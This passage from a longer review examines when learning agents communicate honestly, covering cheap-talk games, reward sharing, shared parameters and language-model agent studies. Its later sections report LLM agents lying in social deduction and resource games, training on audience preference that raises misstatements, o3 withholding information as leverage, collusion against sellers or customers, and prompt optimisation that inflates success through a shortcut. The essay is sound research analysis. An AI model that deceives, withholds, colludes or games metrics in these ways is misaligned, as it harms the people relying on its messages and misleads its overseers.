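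The success in Cleanup with influence alone is also weaker evidence about selfish senders than it seems. The senders' symbols were rewarded only for influence, not for apples, so the senders had a reason to communicate but nothing to gain by misdirecting a rival.

### What simple learners settle on

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated two selfish learners in the Crawford–Sobel game. Both learned by much the same method as the sender in Calvano and colleagues' study. The game ran for up to ten million rounds, and both learners experimented less and less as it went on. Neither could base its choices on what the other had done in earlier rounds, so reputation and punishment played no part.

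The learners converged to a Nash equilibrium and exchanged substantial information, though less as the sender's bias grew. At intermediate levels of bias, the amount matched that of the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Learners with different interests thus used cheap talk about as well as the theory allows, without sharing rewards or remembering one another.

The agents fell back to the second-best equilibrium when it was almost as good for the sender as the best one. In the continuous game with a bias of 0.24, just below the point where the two-interval code becomes impossible, the sender loses 0.136 on average with two intervals and 0.141 with babbling, so it has very little reason to maintain the better code. The gap is much larger with a bias of 0.1, where the losses are 0.041 and 0.093.

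An earlier version of the paper found that ten senders and ten receivers, paired at random, could learn a common code as informative as a single pair's. It also found that when low states were more common than high ones, the receiver ended up doing worse than if it had ignored the sender. This counts against the argument that messages can't harm listeners who are free to ignore them. The paper had no convincing explanation for the result.

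By contrast, the biased sender's code in Calvano and colleagues' simulations kept cycling in a pattern they call an escalator. In each lower state, the sender starts using the message that belonged to a higher state. Eventually it sends the lowest message only in occasional random trials, so the receiver treats that message as uninformative and responds with an action near the middle of the scale. The sender then starts using this message for states near the middle, and the process continues.

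The two studies differ in ways that could explain why one code settles and the other doesn't. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver learned in the same way as the sender, and both eventually stopped experimenting. Calvano and colleagues' receiver always gave the best response to the sender's current habits, while the sender never entirely stopped experimenting. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) show that, under a standard condition, play converges to a single informative equilibrium if each side keeps switching to its best response. Their players must use monotonic strategies, so a sender can't move from a higher message to a lower one as the state rises. This restriction would stop the code from continually changing, because the sender couldn't reuse the lowest message for states in the middle.

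Both studies of learning algorithms suggest that biased senders are most open when they learn less thoroughly. In the earlier version of Condorelli and Furlan's paper, learners that experimented little often communicated more than in equilibrium, and further experimentation brought them closer to it. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, a biased sender did worse when its experimentation declined more slowly. Since the receiver always chose its best response, a worse average result for the sender means that the receiver got less information. When their interests were identical, a very slow decline instead led to full disclosure nearly every time. A biased agent's openness may therefore not last through further training, so anyone who relies on it has reason to check.

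It is unclear whether the receiver has to learn faster than the sender. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower receiver could widen the cycles or cause communication to collapse into babbling. Condorelli and Furlan's results suggest that a receiver can at least manage with the same learning method as the sender, though they used a very small game and ran it for a great many rounds.

Better communication between two learners can still harm other people. Condorelli and Furlan cite evidence that bidders in some American radio spectrum auctions used the last digits of their bids as a code to avoid competing for the same licences. They expect that sophisticated algorithms could also learn to collude explicitly. Two individually rewarded agents might then be honest with each other at the expense of a seller or a customer. Critics of team reward tend to associate this harm with teams.

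### Starting with a working code

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. If cooperation means a common reward, the later experiments rule this claim out, since selfish agents learned to communicate on the circle, in the revised fruit game and in the Crawford–Sobel game. The claim remains plausible if cooperation means only that both sides gain from being understood. Noukhovitch and colleagues largely agree with that version, because they also hold that an agent with nothing to gain from communication shouldn't be expected to learn it.

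The dispute is about how to interpret silence in tasks where nobody knows in advance who would gain from a message. Both fruit studies tested whether agents could develop a code during training, so an agent that never found a use for the channel is hard to distinguish from one that found it harmful. The masking experiment reduced this ambiguity by making the code easy, but to do that it gave messages a fixed, truthful meaning.

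A more direct test would train pairs of agents on their total reward until they communicate well, then reward each agent only for its own points and continue training. If selfish agents' only difficulty is finding a code, they should keep using the one they have learned. If one of them gains from silence, its messages should become uninformative, and if it gains from deception, they should become false while its partner still believes them. The experimenter would need to compare each agent's reward with what it earns when the channel is closed, and check whether the receiver gains by acting on each message.

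The fruit game is well suited to this because its two ending rules lead to opposite predictions for the same agents. Soon after the switch to individual reward, the first mover should stop revealing its proposals under the original rule, but it should keep revealing them under the matching rule because it can't get a deal otherwise.

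## Machine counterparts of kinship: mixed rewards and shared parameters

Kinship had two effects in the robot experiments. Clones carried the same genome, so they behaved alike. Each clone also gained when the others scored well, because high scorers passed on their shared genome. People who train learning agents can separate these effects. They can give an agent a share of the reward earned by another agent with a different network, or they can run copies of one network and reward each copy only for its own success. Both arrangements resemble relatedness, but only shared reward gives a sender a stake in what happens to its listener.

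### Genes written into the reward

The most literal translation of kinship comes from Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. They gave each agent a genotype, a string of numbers that affects nothing except its reward. If h is the proportion of positions at which two genotypes match, agent i's reward is

rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ rⱼ

where the sum covers the other agents. They created 64 agents, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes, and had them play a prisoner's dilemma with one another. Cooperating cost an agent c and gave its opponent b. The agents could recognise each opponent but could not see its genotype. They learned to cooperate with opponents for which h exceeded c/b, which is Hamilton's rule with h in place of r. When each agent received only its own payoff, they all defected.

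The reward formula has the rule built in, so the experiment mainly shows that simple learners can find it. The weight h also differs slightly from relatedness because it includes matches that occur by chance. Two random strings match at half of their positions, so these agents give a typical stranger's payoff a weight of 0.5. Hamilton's r counts only similarity beyond chance and is zero for such a stranger. An h of 0.75 corresponds to an r of 0.5, so this reward makes agents more generous than natural selection would make organisms with the same genes.

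A gene-based reward can also describe relationships that don't divide into teams. Rosseau and colleagues imagine an agent A that shares 60% of its genes with B and with C, while B and C share only 20% with each other. If resources are so scarce that helping is worthwhile only for agents that share more than 50% of their genes, A has reason to cooperate with both while B and C fight. The theory of cheap talk suggests that A could also be honest with B and C while they mislead each other. The experiments didn't test this, because they measured cooperation and the agents sent no messages. Most other studies of mixed rewards also measured cooperation without letting agents send messages.

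### Weights that a designer sets

A simpler scheme gives an agent a fixed weight on its partner's payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

with α set by the designer to 0 or 0.5. In a Stag Hunt, two players each choose whether to hunt or forage. Hunting together pays each of them 2, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone brings a loss, for example of 6. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks that its partner will hunt with a probability above 7/8. With α = 0.5, a player that forages while its partner hunts alone bears part of the partner's loss, and the threshold falls to 7/16. Agents that start by choosing at random are therefore much more likely to end up hunting together. In the simulations, making one of the two agents prosocial helped almost as much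 as making both prosocial, because once one of them hunts reliably, the other does best to join it.

A prosocial weight would not help agents start to communicate in the simplest case, where sender and receiver already earn the same reward, because any mixture of their rewards is that same reward. The problem resembles the Stag Hunt in that an informative signal is useless until the other agent responds to it. But the weight works in the Stag Hunt by making the lone hunter's loss count against its partner, and a sender that isn't penalized for signaling loses nothing when its signals are ignored.

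Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a selfish partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that including the partner's payoff makes the reward noisier. This noise may explain why complete sharing is not always best. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) gave each agent a "credo", a set of fixed weights on its own reward, its team's mean reward and the whole population's mean reward. They tested 21 combinations of weights in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, with six agents in three teams of two.

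An agent that puts a weight of 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on the mean reward of the six agents gives its own payoff a total weight of 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33 and each other agent's payoff a weight of 0.13, which is equivalent to a relatedness of 0.4. Agents with this mixture earned an average of 305.5, compared with 230.3 for agents rewarded only with the population's mean (full sharing, or a relatedness of 1). In the typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and only two picked apples. The cleaners earned so much from the two pickers that they never learned to pick apples. A small additional reward for their own apples led two of them to switch.

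Hamilton's rule doesn't predict this result, because clones have the strongest possible interest in dividing the work well. A follow-up, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), proposes a version with self-tuning weights instead of fixed ones.

The analogy with kinship also fails to predict how some agents treat outsiders. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), also by Radke, Larson and Brecht, 30 agents played prisoner's dilemmas in teams that shared all rewards equally, and each agent could see which team its opponent belonged to. When cooperating took 1 from an agent's payoff and added 2 to its opponent's, agents in five teams of six cooperated with teammates and defected against everyone else, as kin selection would predict. When the benefit to the opponent rose to 5, they cooperated with everyone, although helping an outsider still reduced their team's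 total payoff by 1 in that round. Radke and colleagues suggest that the strong rewards from helping teammates encouraged cooperation in general. If so, agents may also be honest with outsiders out of habit, and it would be unwise to rely on that honesty where a lie would bring a large gain.

### A target instead of a weight

Social value orientation is a term from psychology for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward. They define an agent's reward angle as

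θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward)

and subtract a penalty proportional to the difference between this angle and a target that the experimenters choose. An individualist has a target of 0°, a prosocial agent 45° and an altruist 90°.

This reward can discourage honesty in a way that relatedness can't. Suppose that a sender and its partner each earn 5, and the sender can give a tip that would raise the partner's reward to 9 without reducing its own. Any positive relatedness favours giving the tip. But a prosocial sender is rewarded for keeping the division equal, and the tip would move the reward angle from 45° to 61°, so the sender would lose reward by giving it.

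McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, with five playing at a time. In Cleanup, populations of identical prosocial agents had a collective return of about 1, identical altruists earned 564, and populations with varied targets averaging 75° earned 1,939. In HarvestPatch, where a stripped patch of apples never regrows, identical altruists did best, earning 1,553 against 1,168 for the varied populations. The best mixture of motives therefore depended on the task. The agents couldn't send messages, so the study doesn't show whether agents trained to favour equality would have withheld information.

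### Weights that agents set themselves

Designers can also let agents decide how much reward to share by making gifting one of their actions. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that agents in a one-off game give nothing at equilibrium, since a gift always lowers the giver's payoff. Gifts can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because agents make them at random early in training and a gift can offset the loss from hunting alone. The table shows how often pairs learned to hunt together in 1,024 runs when a gift was worth 10.

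| Loss from hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |

Gifts helped when hunting was risky but slightly reduced cooperation when it wasn't, perhaps because the additional actions made the game harder to explore.

A receiver could make a sender honest through gifts. In the food example, a finder gets 5 for calling and 8 for staying silent. If its partner hands over more than 60% of the 5 it gains from the call, the finder does better by calling and the partner still keeps something. This threshold matches the relatedness of 0.6 above which Hamilton's rule favours calling. But the partner can eat the food and then give nothing, whereas relatedness can't be withdrawn after the call. Gifts would therefore support honesty only if the two met repeatedly or the partner committed to the gift in advance.

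*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes another version of gifting, in which each agent has a fixed budget of gifts for each episode, so giving does not reduce its own reward. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), an agent shares its reward with others according to the social relationship it infers with each, so it can give them different amounts.

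An agent can also learn to give others rewards to change their behaviour. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and earn 10. If the second agent gave the first 2 points for pulling the lever, both would gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering this because it judges an action by the reward in the same episode, while giving a reward to another agent changes that agent's behaviour only after it has learned from the reward.

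Yang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a separate network for deciding how much reward to give the others. After the recipients have learned from one episode, the agents play another. The giver then calculates how its rewards changed the recipients' behaviour and how that behaviour affected its own reward. These agents consistently found the best outcome in the lever game. Each was still trained only to maximise its own reward, unlike relatives, who would help even when they expected nothing back.

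A receiver might likewise learn to reward reports that prove useful, but the method rewards actions that the rewarding agent can observe, and a receiver observes the message without knowing whether it is true. A reward based on the message alone would reinforce false reports just as much as true ones.

### An experiment that measured signals

*Learning to Communicate and Collaborate in a Competitive Multi-Agent Setup* (Siedler, 2023) examined signals under a mixed reward. Three simulated vessels collected floating plastic, and each could turn a signal on or off for a neighbour within 100 metres. A vessel earned 1 for each piece it collected, plus a bonus of 0.01 times the catch of the least successful vessel. The bonuses added up to slightly more than the reward for collecting, so the vessels had a large common interest.

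Average total reward rose from 401 without signals to 606 with them. Siedler concludes that the vessels had developed a useful code, in which turning the signal on meant "move away". When the signal was on, neighbours moved away about 108 times per episode and followed about 71 times. But the signal carried little information about how much plastic was nearby. There were 77.5 pieces nearby on average when it was on and 81.8 when it was off, each with a standard deviation of about 10.

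The vessels may have used the signal mainly to avoid one another. An episode ended early if any vessel crashed or left the area, and episodes lasted 209 steps with signals and 114 without. Vessels collected about 0.87 pieces of plastic per step with signals and 1.21 without, although plastic may also have become scarcer as episodes went on. The experiment did not vary the reward weights, so it can't show whether giving vessels a larger share of others' rewards makes their signals more honest.

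### Why identical networks are not kin

Engineers often run many agents on one network to save computation. Rosseau and colleagues suggest doing this in future work, with a label that identifies whose genotype the network is acting for. Unrelated agents would then share every parameter, even though their rewards made them indifferent or hostile to one another.

The mathematics of learning shows why shared parameters don't create a shared interest. Suppose that a sender chooses message m with probability p(m) and a receiver chooses action a with probability p(a). Their returns, meaning their total rewards for the episode, are R₁ and R₂. Under REINFORCE, each agent moves its weights in the direction that makes its own choice more probable, ∇log p, by an amount proportional to its own return. If the two agents run one network, its combined update is

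∇log p(m) R₁ + ∇log p(a) R₂

Selection among groups of clones instead favours weights that raise the group's total, R₁ + R₂. It works by keeping successful mutations and doesn't calculate a gradient, but the direction in which the total rises fastest is, on average,

[∇log p(m) + ∇log p(a)](R₁ + R₂)

Multiplying this out gives the two terms of the independent update and two more:

∇log p(m) R₂ + ∇log p(a) R₁

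The term ∇log p(m) R₂ credits the message for helping the listener, and ∇log p(a) R₁ credits the action for helping the sender. Training with a team reward includes both terms and independent learning omits both, whether the agents' networks have identical weights or nothing in common.

In the food example, let q be the probability that a forager calls and q′ the probability that its partner does. The forager's average payoff per find is

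4 − 1.5q + 2.5q′

If both run the same network, q and q′ are equal and each earns 4 + q, so always calling would give the highest payoff. But each forager's update holds its partner's calling rate fixed and responds only to the −1.5. The shared network therefore learns to call less, and each copy's average payoff falls from 5 towards 4. Identical copies trained on individual reward behave as if their relatedness were 0, although clones have a relatedness of 1.

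Shared parameters may still help agents to find a code, but they would speed up learning to stay silent just as readily.

The channel itself can supply the missing credit. If messages are continuous numbers, a trainer can calculate how a small change in the message would alter the receiver's loss, and use the result to update the sender's weights. The sender then learns to help the receiver even though its own reward is unchanged. Noukhovitch and colleagues avoided one such method in their circle game because it passes the receiver's gradient to the sender, which they thought would be an unfair advantage between competitors.

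Experimenters could test the derivation with the lamp-signalling robots. Clones selected as individuals evolved useful signals. If ten robots instead shared one network and each updated it from its own food score, with no gradient passing through the light, they should learn to turn their lamps off near the food. Rewarding all ten with the colony's total food score should bring the signals back, whether they shared one network or ran ten different ones.

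### Opponents that shared a network

Confusion about what agents share can affect how researchers interpret an experiment. Singh and colleagues reported that their system, IC3Net, learned to communicate in games that mixed cooperation with competition. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that its opponents shared parameters. They also argue that the game described as mixed involved no real competition, and that the competitive game consisted of a fully cooperative stage and a fully competitive one. They add that the agents essentially did not communicate in the competitive scenario.

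The points about the games are more serious. If the rewards were already cooperative, the agents had reason to communicate regardless of their networks. Sharing parameters alone would not have given opponents a reason to help each other, but it could have made a code easier to find. IC3Net also used continuous signals, so any gradients that passed through them could have given senders credit for helping their opponents. To show honesty between rivals, an experiment therefore needs to give the agents opposing rewards, separate their networks and block such gradients.

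### Copying what succeeds

Shared parameters work like kinship when more successful networks spread more. Cazenille and colleagues describe swarms in which robots send their network weights to neighbours during a task, sometimes with an estimate of their own performance. A robot that helps a neighbour with the same weights therefore helps those weights spread. In earlier work they cite, robots gave up some of their chances of survival to help robots they shared information with.

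Copying successful networks isn't enough to produce cooperation if partners meet at random. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used population-based training, which trains many networks at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. They trained 50 agents, drew five at random for each game, and copied agents according to their individual returns. The agents earned a total of about 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, the total a group gets by picking every apple as fast as possible. They failed because, although copying fills the population with relatives, random matching makes a partner no more likely than chance to be one.

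Wang and colleagues then let evolution and learning work on different parts of the agent. A policy network chose actions, and a small reward network calculated an inner reward from how well each of the five players had recently done. Within each game, the policy network learned from the agent's own apples plus this inner reward. Over many games, evolution copied policy networks according to their own returns and reward networks according to the group's total return. All five players in a game shared the same reward network but had different policy networks.

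Groups trained this way did about as well as those with the best hand-designed inner reward. When each agent had its own reward network, evolved on its own return, the agents did no better than the baseline in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Evolution on group success thus found a useful weight on other players' rewards, which a designer has to choose in the prosocial and credo schemes. Wang and colleagues think it was enough in Cleanup for agents to find others' rewards rewarding, while Harvest seemed to need a more complicated formula.

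Individual reward networks succeeded when the experimenters matched cooperative agents with one another, which made partners more alike than random pairing would. But matching had no effect on agents without reward networks, probably because they learned only from their own apples, which taught them to be selfish faster than selection could favour cooperation.

The experimenters also removed the problem of honesty. They measured cooperation from agents' actions, so no agent could get better partners by pretending to be cooperative, and they gave the reward network every player's true rewards. Agents that had to report their own success might exaggerate or conceal it to influence the others. In one version, the inner reward depended on each player's prediction of its own future rewards, which is closer to a signal. This version was less stable and usually did worse, but it did very well when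 gradients could pass between agents through the predictions, as the derivation would suggest, because each prediction then received credit for its effect on other players.

The useful measure of a learning agent's kinship with a listener is the weight that the agent's training puts on the listener's payoff, divided by the weight it puts on the agent's own payoff. Unlike the genetic relatedness of siblings, this ratio can change with further training, and inspecting the agent's network doesn't reveal it. Two copies of a network that learned to be honest under team reward will start out honest with each other. If their owners then train each copy only on its own profit, the ratio falls to zero, though the copies may still look almost identical.

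## Evidence from language-model agents

The networks and robots in the earlier experiments began with signals that meant nothing. Language models start with a shared language, so they don't have to develop a code, and the lack of one can't explain an agent's silence. They also bring habits from their training. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that training on human feedback penalises open falsehoods but often reinforces hedging and omission. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that agents, as listeners, may abandon a correct answer when a majority gives a wrong one. Unlike an untrained network, which has to learn that messages are worth following, a language model may believe a false report the first time it reads one.

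These agents' incentives can come from a prompt, from training or from how a developer chooses between their messages. A developer can prompt a model to win a game or maximise a team's revenue, but the model's weights stay the same whether it succeeds or fails. Reward in training does change the weights. A developer can also compare rival messages and keep the one the audience prefers, which works like selection. A different prompt may stop a model from lying if the original prompt caused it, but if training has made lying more likely, the model may also lie in other tasks.

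### Impostors who rarely lie outright

In the game Among Us, a few players are secretly impostors, who win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. When someone reports a body, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject. Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew size and number of impostors. Llama 3.2 played every part, and the prompt told each player its role.

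Another model, Gemini, sorted the players' statements into falsehoods, concealment and equivocation, which is vague language that misleads but is technically true. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human judgements 86% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 73% of the time. Of the statements counted as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% were falsehoods and 0.7% were concealment, and the rest were missing or impossible to classify. None of the three forms of deception predicted which side won.

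These figures are probably a better measure of how vaguely the agents talked than of how often they deceived one another. Equivocation was the most common category for crewmates as well as impostors, and a crewmate who saw nothing can be vague without misleading anyone. Concealment is easy to miss because it doesn't show in the wording. Games with more ejections also contained more equivocation (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger attribute to social pressure. But every ejection requires a meeting, and more meetings mean more talk of every kind.

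The agents' language differed only slightly between impostors and crewmates. Almost everything they said was a suggestion or instruction about what to do next. Claims about facts, including denials and alibis, made up 1.7% of impostors' statements and 0.5% of crewmates'. A prompt that rewarded deception was therefore not enough to make this model lie often, though the model may have lacked the skill to lie well.

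### Announcements that the next move contradicts

Researchers can compare what agents announce with what they do, which avoids having to judge the agents' wording. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) does this in a game with 20 agents, all run by GPT-5-mini. Each agent built industry and weapons, which depleted a shared biosphere, and could attack one neighbour per turn to steal its industry. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. In most versions, agents announced whom they would attack on the next turn, if anyone. The researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent's next action contradicted it.

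Across about 18,700 announcements, the lie rate was 44% when the prompt didn't mention lying and 65% when it permitted lying. Agents named one target and attacked another in 17% of announcements under the first prompt and 34% under the second, which accounts for most of the increase. Empty threats rose less. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of all announcements.

Some of the 44% were probably changes of plan, because agents chose their attacks a turn after announcing them, when their neighbours' forces had changed. Changes of plan explain the extra 21 percentage points less well, since the rules were the same with and without permission to lie. The models' truthfulness thus seems to depend partly on whether the prompt treats lying as acceptable.

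Bhandary and colleagues also ran versions in which each agent saw how often its neighbours' announcements had matched their actions. The overall lie rate hardly changed, although agents broke fewer promises of peace. The share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40% to 54% without permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% with it. Exposure seems to have helped the group without making its members more truthful overall, perhaps because being caught making empty threats had little consequence for an agent beyond preventing it from making more.

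The researchers had falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere. In a further test, they told some agents how much of the biosphere remained but didn't correct the false belief. The lie rate stayed between 65% and 70%, according to the detailed results, although the paper's introduction describes it as falling. Agents that knew the level made more empty threats and fewer attacks on unannounced targets. When the biosphere was large, they also used more of it, leaving 57% instead of 73%.

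### Training on what an audience prefers

Experiments with prompts show how a model acts in an assigned role, but a company that sells through a language model can train it on what sells. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most readers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

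The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that gained nothing from training would win half its contests against the original. GPT-4o checked the messages for misstatements, defined as misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages with misstatements, before | Messages with misstatements, after |
|---|---|---|---|
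| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misstatements increased in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in a thousand to 26. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

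It is less clear that false claims won over the readers. Qwen's sales pitches were hardly more successful after training, yet they misrepresented products 40% more often. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. Invented details may have been a by-product of learning to write vivid messages. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Training a model on messages chosen at random would help separate the effect of the audience's preferences from that of further training.

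The audience is harmed in either case. When El and Zou asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, they chose the trained Llama's over the original's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. Like the simulated readers, they were judging appeal and not checking facts. Customers can learn from bad purchases, but misstatements in 1% to 7% of messages may be too rare to make them stop relying on the messages. The writer was rewarded only for being chosen, whether or not the reader chose well.

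Other training methods reward models for working together. According to Chen and colleagues, MAPoRL rewards correct answers and discussion that corrects or persuades, while MAGRPO uses cooperative reinforcement learning, in which agents share a reward. Neither reward guarantees honest messages. An agent rewarded for persuading others has a reason to sound certain, so persuasion should be rewarded only when it moves a listener towards the right answer. Agents that share a reward still have to discover which messages helped, a problem CoSIR addresses by scoring each statement. Under either method, a higher rate of correct answers wouldn't show whether the messages had become more truthful.

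### Groups that don't pool what they know

Agents can fail to inform one another even when they all want the same result. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built the HiddenBench test around decisions that no member of a group can get right alone. In one task, four agents choose whether to take refuge in one of two towns or at North Hill. They all know that the towns are well supplied and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to the first town, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two hold facts that together imply a fire in the tunnel to the second town. North Hill is the right choice, since it can also be reached by a driveway.

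Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% for groups that had to pool them. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, but its groups scored 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for a single agent with all the facts. No agent gained by keeping a fact to itself, so the low scores are not evidence of selfishness. The agents didn't know that their information differed, and they tended to settle on whichever option the shared facts favoured.

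Li and colleagues changed the discussion in 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them. In one version, every agent began by stating everything it knew. In another, agents spent two rounds each sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence and voted.

| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
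|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Structured exchange of facts and doubts | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every fact stated at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had heard them, but they lacked the skill to recognise which facts the others were missing. In three tasks where GPT-4.1 scored 73% with full information, instructing its groups to share everything raised their accuracy only to 47%. Discussion also helped larger groups less, improving accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The larger groups had different tasks, which may account for part of the decline.

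### Withholding without a reason

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied agents that had no difficulty knowing what others needed. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information. A public directory showed which agents held each piece, and agents could request and send pieces freely. The prompt told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, but the revenue from a task went only to the agent that completed it. Answering a request therefore did not affect the sender's own earnings.

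OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request. Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79% as many. Yadav and colleagues then automated the requests and the answers separately. When every request was answered automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When the requests were automated and the agents only had to answer, o3 reached 15%. About 39% of its private reasoning passages contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

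The same test is less convincing for the smaller o3-mini. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests, but in ordinary play it answered about 95% of requests truthfully. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

Paying agents $1,000 for each truthful answer, a tenth of the value of a task, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to about 100, out of roughly 204 possible. Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared information readily, did slightly worse with the bonus. The experiment supports rewarding individual messages, at least for models that otherwise withhold information. It also shows that a team objective in a prompt is not equivalent to a team reward in training, because o3 was instructed to help the group and still treated information as something to trade. The system could limit the bonus to truthful answers because it had the true value of every piece of information.

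### Changing one agent's share of the reward

In these studies, the researchers either kept the reward rule fixed or added a bonus. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, comes closer to comparing individual and team reward, by varying how much of the team's payoff an agent receives while keeping the model and the task the same. One agent can either earn 0.35 from a task of its own or give that up and pay a search fee, k, to find out which option is dangerous for another agent. A scripted partner ensures that the team succeeds if the agent searches and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 in total. If the agent's share of that is α, it gains by searching when

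α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, the agent therefore needs at least 45% of the team's payoff to break even on the search. With a smaller share, the agent loses by searching, even though the team gains more than the fee.

Malenfant described the payoffs in the prompt and recorded 3,015 decisions by each model. GPT-5.6 Sol never searched when its share was just below the threshold and always searched when its share was just above it. Nemotron-3 Ultra did almost the same. Claude Fable 5 searched in 98% of the cases where searching left it worse off, although it correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff. In its explanations, it sometimes gave priority to the other agent's safety.

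That generosity did not carry over to the full game, where both agents made their own decisions. Fable 5 searched 56% of the time when searching was free, but only 6% when the fee was 0.15. A model's helpful behaviour in one set-up is thus weak evidence of how it will behave in a similar one.

The experiment measures whether an agent will give something up to discover useful information. It doesn't test honesty, because no agent gains from its partner's mistakes. To test honesty, an experimenter could let the agent profit from the partner's wrong choice, give it the hidden fact outright, and vary its share of the team's payoff in the same way. The share at which the agent switched from false warnings to true ones would show how much common interest that model needed to be honest. Repeating the test after training the model on each reward would show whether the results from prompting had predicted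 its behavior after training.

### One owner's team of agents

A company that runs several agents on a joint project controls all their rewards, so it can give each agent the team's total reward plus credit for individual messages it can check. The most likely failure inside such a team is that no agent mentions an important fact. A fixed round in which every agent states what it knows is a cheaper first remedy than further training, and a bonus for truthful answers may help with models that bargain. Outside the team, the danger is that agents will deceive customers or supervisors whenever doing so raises the team's total.

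The owner of a team of agents can run the same tasks with ordinary discussion and with all the facts disclosed at the start, then compare the results to see how much worse the team does when its agents fail to share what they know. The owner needs to check the team's statements to outsiders against the facts separately.

A team's success rate can be misleading on its own. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions for the model Muse Spark 1.1 so that it would score higher in the full game. The success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the rate at which the agents searched for the hidden danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. They had learned that the option that looked best was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when he reversed it.

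His alternative, CREDIT, creates versions of a task that look identical to the agents but contain different dangers. It replays each version with and without the search, and credits the search only if it improves the result in every version. An owner can run a similar test on a team's messages. If changing a fact that only one agent knows never changes the team's decision, the messages probably aren't conveying that fact.

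### Copies of one model

Copies of one model that work for one owner on one task can share a reward like any other team. Identical weights alone don't give them a stake in one another's payoffs, so they need that shared reward as much as different models would. A copy that checks another's work should earn reward only for accurate checks, not for the other copy's success. Copies may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between models with different training.

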